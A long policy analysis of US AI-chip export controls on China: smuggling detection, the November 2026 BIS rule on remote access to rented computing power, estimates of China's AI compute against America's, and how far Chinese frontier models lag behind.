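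Higher penalties might deter people within reach of American courts, though they would not help detect smuggling. Criminal offenders can face 20 years in prison, which is a stronger threat than a fine except to dealers who stay in China. The maximum civil fine is normally twice the value of the transaction. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a dealer sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million. A $100 million fine would cancel the expected profit only if the chance of having to pay it were above 53%. Another dealer made $50 million on chips that cost $180 million, so the chance would only need to be above 14%. Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% falls between the two, so fines alone may deter the low-margin trade but leave the most profitable deals worth the risk.

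Location checks could find missing chips without a visit. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a message that only a particular chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,800 kilometres away.

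A location check is much less informative if the chip does not respond. The chip could be in China, but it could also be broken, in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet, so someone would still have to investigate. The check would also pass a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company was using remotely.

Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require foreign AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that depends more on the customer. It is a small program that runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software has no GPS receiver and cannot switch a chip off.

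Fleet Intelligence should help with a gap like Megaspeed's. If a company has bought 136,000 chips and can verify only 86,000, BIS would know to ask about the other 50,000. But Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The new requirement also applies only to cloud companies, so it could miss a buyer who claims to be in another business.

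The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement and extend it to Nvidia's competitors. The bill as introduced in 2025 would also have required companies to tell BIS when they learned that a chip had been diverted. How much diversion it would detect depends on whether the Commerce Department requires a technical location check or accepts a customer's inventory records, which a dishonest customer could falsify. Neither method would help much in finding chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to report them.

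## Computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia sends its data over a network to someone else's data centre and receives the results the same way, without ever taking possession of the chip. Until November 2026, the industry generally treated such remote access as lawful in any quantity.

### Why renting looked lawful

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or hands over. BIS had advised that a cloud provider does neither, because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

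That advice did not cover how the chips reached the data centre. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to sell AI chips that were "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. The regulation did not specify whether chips sold to a Malaysian operator were "for" the Chinese company that would rent them, and many sellers apparently assumed they were not.

BIS did little to correct them. Even its stricter guidance of May 2026 let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

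A Chinese developer could not buy Nvidia's B200 but could apparently rent thousands of them. Operators built data centres in Southeast Asia to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. Distance matters little, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes no difference to a training run that lasts weeks.

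Chip imports are a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese firms rent in these countries. Data centres there also serve local and American customers, and smugglers have sent some of the chips on to China.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, The Straits Times reported. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents overseas at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

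One million H100-equivalents is more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and more than its median estimate of 660,000 for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Rented chips are probably also more useful for training than smuggled ones, because a tenant can get thousands of them in one building with a fast network, while smuggled chips often arrive in small lots.

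The Institute for Progress also estimated that remote access could account for about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). If Wang's 30% figure for 2026 is right, that share would barely change even as the amount of rented computing power nearly tripled. The think tank must therefore have expected China's other sources to grow almost as fast. If they grow more slowly, rented chips would make up more than a third of the total, and losing them would hurt China more.

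### The new control on data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence to send AI chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case.

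Suppose a Japanese operator wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and rent some of them to Chinese companies.

1. The supplier asks for the operator's records on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.
2. The supplier adds up what all the Chinese customers can use. If Tencent rents 150 B300s and a Chinese start-up rents 100, the total is 250 × 54,000, or 13.5 million TPP. Neither customer would exceed the threshold alone, but together they do.
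3. The supplier includes any linked data centres. These are sites that share work and resources over a network as a single system, even if the connection is only digital.
4. If the total is above 12 million, the supplier needs a licence. If it is below, the supplier can ship the chips but must warn the operator that a later change of use may need BIS's permission, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

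Read literally, the control applies to every AI chip going to a data centre over the threshold, including chips meant for the centre's Japanese customers. An operator that depends on regular Nvidia deliveries therefore has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers or move them to a separate site.

The control also applies after delivery. If the operator bought its chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to Tencent above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Japan, and the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

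Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the control either. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the control also covers a customer from another country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese user. A Singaporean start-up that trained a model for Alibaba would count towards the 12 million. The rule's preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, also mentions "providing" models to a Chinese company, which on a broad reading could include a European developer that only sells a Chinese company access to its chatbot.

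The main geographical gap in the controls is the United States. Section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips installed in Virginia, because those chips have not left the country.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
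|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B300's limit is tighter for tenants whose software needs 8-bit numbers, because the chip's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, 223 B300s do only about as much work as 500 H100s, so these tenants lose a third of the allowance by renting the newer chips.

Frontier training runs use far more chips than the threshold. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, 21 times the threshold, and the largest clusters have grown much larger since. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need four years to do the same work, and 223 B300s would also be too slow for a run of this size.

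Smaller clusters can still produce good models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, its main model of late 2024. H100s do arithmetic at about the same speed as H800s, and 758 of them could supply that many hours in five months. The reported total excludes experiments before the final run, and V3 is no longer near the frontier. A Chinese start-up could do useful research below the threshold, but it could not keep up with the leading laboratories that way.

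Inference is harder to limit because it does not need one large cluster. A Chinese company could in principle rent 750 H100s at each of 100 unconnected data centres and use all 75,000 chips to serve users. It would have to find 100 operators willing to take the legal risk, keep the sites from sharing work, and avoid being the main customer at any of them. BIS now says that chips need a licence under the 2023 control if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that control applies even below 12 million TPP.

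### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that already gave Chinese companies "significant" computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Applying by that date may not be enough if BIS is slow to decide.

The penalty for missing the deadline is unclear. BIS threatens "future export restrictions", which would matter a great deal to an operator that needs more chips but less to one with a finished data centre. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" or identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. A&O Shearman thinks operators can reasonably expect the term "significant" to include anything above 12 million TPP.

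Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems choose which products to show a shopper or which video to play next, so the exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such work and must not generate new text, images, audio, video or software. A cluster used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would not qualify. BIS may have trouble detecting such mixed use, since the same chips can do both jobs and a customer's report describes only what the customer claims to be doing.

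### Licences for five countries

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. If the operator in the earlier example were in Malaysia, its supplier would need a licence even if the operator had no Chinese customers. BIS will consider how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators, as well as the risk to US security.

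To use the exemption for companies with an American parent, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the buyer, its ultimate parent, any additional users, and the number, model and TPP of the chips. The exemption does not cover section 744.24. Microsoft could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there.

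The effect on local operators could be severe even if BIS approves most applications, because American competitors can receive chips without waiting. The Commerce Department can also add countries to the list. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions.

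Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. It does not explicitly mention renting computing power. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cover access through cloud services. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

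BIS's request for new powers is good evidence that it doubted its existing ones, though an agency may also ask Congress to remove a doubt it considers weak. Its existing powers may support some parts of the rule better than others. Requiring a licence to ship new chips to a data centre that serves Alibaba is much like older controls on selling machines to a factory that makes advanced chips, because in both cases the seller ships a physical item and knows how the buyer will use it. BIS has a weaker legal case when it tells a foreign operator to get a licence to keep renting out chips that it legally imported years ago, because nothing is being shipped.

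A legal challenge would be difficult even on that point. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual law under which American courts review regulations, and an operator that sued would risk damaging its relationship with the agency that licenses its chips.

The rule's origin is also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule's origin has no obvious bearing on whether it is legal, but it could affect licensing, because the BIS officials who decide the licences may be less strict or less prepared than the people who wrote the rule.

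### Did these services already need a licence?

BIS says its broad reading of "for" has applied since 2023, so in its view some of these arrangements were illegal all along. It wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

The claim is more plausible for some data centres than others. If an operator built a site for ByteDance, bought the chips ByteDance asked for and rented nearly all of them to ByteDance, it is natural to say the chips were for ByteDance. A cloud provider with hundreds of customers is much less likely to have bought any particular chip for one of them, and BIS's test of more than half would usually exclude it.

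Still, companies had good reason to read the 2023 rule more narrowly. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and it did not announce the 50% test until November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". A company that reports itself may get a lower penalty, but it would also concede a violation that BIS might struggle to prove. If it doesn't report, it may find it harder to get licences or loans for its next data centre.

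### The first effects

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training the next versions of Tencent's models would probably take longer. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that both companies were turning to Chinese chips to expand their cloud businesses. Alibaba has money to spend, since its capital expenditure rose 60% in the July–September quarter to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

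Lau and Wu were predicting the rule's effects. They spoke within a day of it taking effect and three months before the deadline for existing services. Managers could also blame the rule for delays that have other causes. But listed companies seldom volunteer that their next product will be late, so the warnings deserve some weight.

Suppliers reacted just as quickly. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, said at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. The new country licences would explain suspended deliveries even to data centres with no Chinese customers, so the suspensions don't measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

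A paused loan is more direct evidence. Bankers stopped work on $480 million of financing for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. At $3.5 million for a rack of 72 B200s, the money would buy about 137 racks with a combined TPP of 355 million, nearly 30 times the threshold. The operator would certainly need a licence, and lenders evidently do not want to risk $480 million on the operator getting one.

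Ho expects Chinese companies to compete fiercely for computing power at home. He thinks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are in the best position because they invested early in domestic data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals.

Beijing had already criticised the American guidance of May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). Lawyers told Liu's newspaper that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction, a description that fits the November rule less well. An anonymous scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that China should treat the new curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". His view fits Beijing's policy of favouring domestic chips, but he was not speaking for the government.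 A decision to let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would show more clearly how worried Beijing is.

### What to watch by mid-2027

The most informative number will be the amount of computing power BIS licenses after the February deadline. The rule allows case-by-case approval, so BIS could let most existing services continue and use the licences mainly to collect information. If BIS refuses most applications but Chinese customers still have access in June, the problem is enforcement.

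As a rough baseline, the Institute for Progress projects that the computing power Chinese companies use overseas would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million over 2027. That implies about 1.7 million at mid-year if the percentage growth is steady, or 1.9 million if the same amount is added each month. If Chinese companies can still use only about 1 million by then, the rule has probably stopped the growth. If they can use far fewer, it has also cut off access to chips they were already using. A total near 1.7 million would suggest that the rule is having little effect, unless China's demand had grown faster than the think tank expected.

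Nobody publishes the total computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, but some indirect evidence should appear. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A data centre that lost a large Chinese tenant should use less electricity until it found a new one. If the rule makes Chinese companies lose access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia, rental prices for those chips should rise in China relative to Malaysia.

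A fall in Malaysian chip imports alone would be weak evidence that Chinese companies had stopped renting computing power abroad, because they could rent in Japan, Europe or the United States instead. Growth in chip imports elsewhere, a surge in small data centres with just under 758 H100s each, or an implausibly large number of reported recommender systems would suggest that renting had moved rather than stopped.

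## How to add up China's computing power and compare it with America's

Chinese companies had access to about 3 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the start of 2026. About 2 million were in China, and the companies rented the other million abroad. The total combines three estimates from ChinaTalk with one of smuggled chips from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Supply, in H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High | Date | Source |
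|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| All chips in China | 1,245,000 | 2,024,000 | 3,270,000 | | Sum |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
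| Total | 1,845,000 | 3,050,000 | 5,070,000 | | Sum |

Most of the legal imports needed no licence when Nvidia sold them, and none are H200s. ChinaTalk's own figure for smuggled chips is 452,000, which is why its published total is 2.8 million.

Other figures also put the chips in China at about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 1.98 million. A New York Times article excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* used Epoch AI data to put Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. That data covers Huawei but apparently not the smaller Chinese designers, which add about 204,000 in ChinaTalk's count. Adding those and the smuggled chips gives 1.16 + 0.20 + 0.66 = 2.02 million. These checks are weak confirmation because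 they share much of their data with the table.

ChinaTalk's second estimate is a better test. Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing. ChinaTalk is still confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude.

The range in the bottom row is probably too wide. It adds up all the low values and all the high values, as ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million also does, but four estimates are unlikely to be far too high at the same time. If their errors are independent, a better approximation squares each estimate's distance from its low or high value, adds the squares and takes the square root. In millions:

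- low end = 3.05 − √(0.34² + 0.07² + 0.37² + 0.43²) ≈ 2.4
- high end = 3.05 + √(0.20² + 0.11² + 0.94² + 0.77²) ≈ 4.3

Nearly all of the uncertainty at the high end comes from smuggled and rented chips. Better data on Huawei would hardly reduce it.

### The total in December 2026

A rough update gives 4.2 million to 4.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026:

1. Chinese designers should make about 1.1 million during the year, which brings domestic chips to 2.0 million.
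2. Beijing has let in about 10,000 H200s for each of several companies. If there are five such companies, legal imports rise to 510,000.
3. The smuggled stock is still 660,000 if smuggling stopped at the end of 2025, and 1.14 million if it continued at the 2025 rate.
4. These add up to between 3.2 million and 3.7 million in China. The Institute for Progress projected another 1 million abroad.

The amount rented could easily be higher. Sigrid Wang's estimate that Chinese companies get 30% of their computing power overseas would imply 1.4 million to 1.6 million. The total also leaves out the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

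### Errors that spoil the sum

It is easy to count a chip twice when combining a source that lists owners with one that lists users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company, while its *AI Chip Users* (2026) assigns it to the developer that uses it. Adding Alibaba's chips from the first to those of a start-up that rents from Alibaba from the second would count the rented chips twice. Researchers may also count a smuggled chip twice if they see it leave Malaysia and later see it on sale in Shenzhen.

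Another common error is to compare one year's production with a stock built up over several years. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet China has about 10% of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022. Both figures can be right. Figures for the stock also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is as much computing power as all the AI chips in China had at the start of the year.

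China's share of the world total depends on whether we count chips that Chinese firms own, chips in China, or chips that Chinese firms can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's later study of customs and production data finds that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes rented chips, is 14% of a world total of 20 million.

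Counting chips instead of computing power makes China look much stronger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS acknowledged that the gap in computing power would be larger, because the American chips are faster. Alibaba's chip unit, for example, had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s.

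Inconsistent units can also make China look much weaker than it is. CSIS compared a Chinese target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations per second) with 2.21 million American H100s and found that the US had about 30 times as much computing power. It counted each H100 as 4 petaflops, which is the chip's 8-bit speed with sparsity. At the ordinary 16-bit speed of about 1 petaflop, the US would have about seven times as much. Official Chinese figures are often hard to convert for the same reason. A ChinaTalk reader cited a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would equal about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, but 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones.

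Even with consistent units, a total based on peak speed overstates usable computing power. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of an H100's performance, less than its specifications imply. If every Chinese chip fell short by the same proportion, the 904,000 in the table would shrink to about 710,000. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents for each Nvidia chip, a Huawei chip would be worth about 0.6 of an H100, similar to the result in DeepSeek's tests.

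For inference, the H100-equivalent may also understate how fast the leaders' advantage is growing. By a separate Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. Most of this growth went to buyers of the newest chips, which Chinese companies can seldom buy. But the H100-equivalent also understates how much inference China's H20s can do.

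Finally, some chips in the total are not working. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. The oldest legal imports, the A100s, A800s and a few AMD chips, amount to about 101,000 H100-equivalents, so retiring all of them would reduce the stock in China by 5%. New chips can also wait weeks or months for installation, and data centres can be partly empty. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use at Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, based on a reported occupancy rate for the area. American data centres have idle machines too, so a correction for idleness should apply to both countries.

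### Three comparisons with the United States

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power within its borders as China does. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, those shares come to 14.4 million and 2 million. Adding the 1 million that Chinese companies rented abroad would cut the ratio to less than five to one, but a fair comparison would also have to add what American companies use abroad.

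The gap is wider between the largest companies in each country. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two and a half times China's total. Epoch AI puts all Chinese customers in one category, so it has no separate figures for Alibaba or ByteDance. But a company with a quarter of China's computing power would have had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Google's total.

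Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train the best model, though. Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. So an American developer may be able to use far more computing power than it owns, or far less than its parent company owns.

A country's largest single cluster is a better guide to its biggest possible training run than its total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei reached about 130,000 in January 2026, and Huawei's at Horinger had 81,000 by August. The largest American cluster passed 130,000 between September 2024 and February 2025, so Zhangbei was only 11 to 16 months behind. But the size of the largest American cluster has doubled every seven months, and Colossus 2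 is now more than eight times as large as Zhangbei was in January.

Chinese companies may have had access to larger clusters outside China than inside it. The DayOne Nusajaya data centre in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026, and Epoch AI projected 490,000 by October. Epoch AI's data doesn't name the site's users, so the whole site shouldn't be counted as China's. Still, the biggest cluster available to a Chinese developer could be several times larger than the biggest one in China, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power may end that access.

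Researchers may also have missed large Chinese sites. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because the figures include only verified systems. CSIS suggested that China could hide a cluster's electricity use at an aluminium smelter or near a large dam. Cooling equipment, which Epoch AI looks for in satellite images, would be harder to hide, but researchers would still have to look in the right place.

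CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to match the leading American runs. It thought China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips and eventually reach 300,000 to 1 million. This was reasonable when the record was 100,000 chips. Matching Colossus 2 today would take more than half the computing power China had at the start of 2026, including many old or smuggled chips that would not work well together. Beijing could direct new chips to one developer, but it would have to take them from companies that already can't get enough.

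### A forecast that depended on Beijing

In early 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60% of that computing power and Huawei Ascends about 25%. A B300 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so his forecast equals roughly 730,000 H100-equivalents, including about 440,000 H200s.

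The American government approved more chips than the forecast required, but Beijing kept nearly all of them out. Early in the year, headlines in Chip Briefing (2026) had already reported that China would limit H200 imports ("basically a ban for now") and that production of the chip had paused.

Without any H200s, the forecast falls to 128,000 B300-equivalents, which is below the bottom of Grunewald's range, so the range gave very little probability to either government blocking the sales. It would have been more useful to give two forecasts, about 290,000 H100-equivalents if Beijing refused the chips and 730,000 if it accepted them, with a probability for each. If the two outcomes were equally likely, their average would be 510,000, which is far from both.

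Grunewald's forecast for Huawei was probably too low. Huawei's quarter of his total is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI later estimated the company's 2026 production at 880,000. He expected a shortage of HBM to limit production of Ascend chips, but over 40% of Epoch AI's figure comes from the 950PR, which seems to use other memory. China may therefore have acquired more computing power in 2026 than he predicted, even though most of the H200s never arrived.

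Forecasts for 2027 have the same problem. Beijing's decision on the H200s in Hong Kong could change the total by 600,000, and American decisions on rented computing power could change it by a million or more.

### Can cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

China has plenty of electricity. Keenable's *AI infrastructure readiness* reports that it generated 10,580 terawatt-hours in 2025, compared with 4,520 in the United States. The government is also moving computing to western regions where power is cheaper, and Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

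Comparing two large data centres shows how much extra power Huawei's chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the figures for Huawei's site, and Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership give those for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. IT power is the capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

| | Horinger (Huawei chips) | Abilene (Nvidia chips) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 510,000 |
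| IT power | 170 MW | 590 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 864 |

To match Abilene with Horinger's chips:

1. The IT power needed is 510,000 ÷ 476, or about 1,070 megawatts. That is 480 more than Abilene has, or 1.8 times as much in total.
2. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. At 30%, the extra capacity is 624 megawatts.
3. Data centres use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. At 70%, the extra consumption is 437 megawatts, or about 3.8 terawatt-hours a year.

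At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $190 million a year. Horinger has cost an estimated $6.4 billion, so a site of the same kind with 510,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $40 billion. The extra electricity used by inefficient chips would cost less than 0.5% of that each year. The ratio of 1.8 is rough, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, but the extra electricity would be affordable even at twice the cost.

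Huawei's newer chips may not improve computing power per megawatt. The next new building at Horinger, due in 2028, should add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or only 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Part of the decline comes from the unit of measurement, which overstates the older 910C's computing power relative to that of the new Ascend 950DT.

Chip production would be a bigger obstacle than electricity, even at national scale. Running 14.4 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency would take about 240 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.3% of China's generation. But at the 2026 rate of 1.1 million a year, Chinese designers would need more than eleven years to make the 12.4 million China lacks, and the United States would keep adding chips in the meantime.

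DeepSeek's plans show the same constraint. According to TechNode (2026), the data centre in Inner Mongolia where it wants to install its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs could eventually use about a gigawatt, but the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. American companies can have the opposite problem. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave was holding about 79,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 while it waited for power capacity to come online. Cheap and plentiful electricity would therefore become a real advantage for China if its companies could get enough chips, but for now it mostly lets them run inefficient ones at little extra cost.

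## How to judge what the shortage does to Chinese frontier models

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power within its borders as China, yet the best Chinese models perform about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a larger computing ratio, about 16, and a lag of six and a half months.

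The computing power of the largest American cluster has doubled every seven months, so a sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, or roughly 20 months, and a sixteenfold gap is roughly 28 months. If models improved only through more computing power, Chinese ones should be about two years behind. Either Chinese developers make up more than a year in other ways, or the measured lags understate how far behind their models are. There is some evidence for both.

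### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

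That test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in April, scores 151.6 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, but the error ranges overlap so widely that Kimi may well count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

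In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 with that of older closed models. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June. On 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which the American developer Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. It did less well on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On those, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

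The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI measures ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was close in ability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GLM-5.2 came out two months after V4, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

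The last row of this table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of its findings.

| Test | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Best open model, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
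| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The newest scores look worse for China. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported scores in late November of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, apparently on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index.

A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The lag was short at GLM-5.2's own level, and nobody could yet measure how long a Chinese model would take to reach 60. (Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so the June and November gaps are not comparable.)

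Percentages are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models at 6% in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 4% on graduate-level science questions, where both models are near the maximum score, and by 47% on rewriting programs in another programming language.

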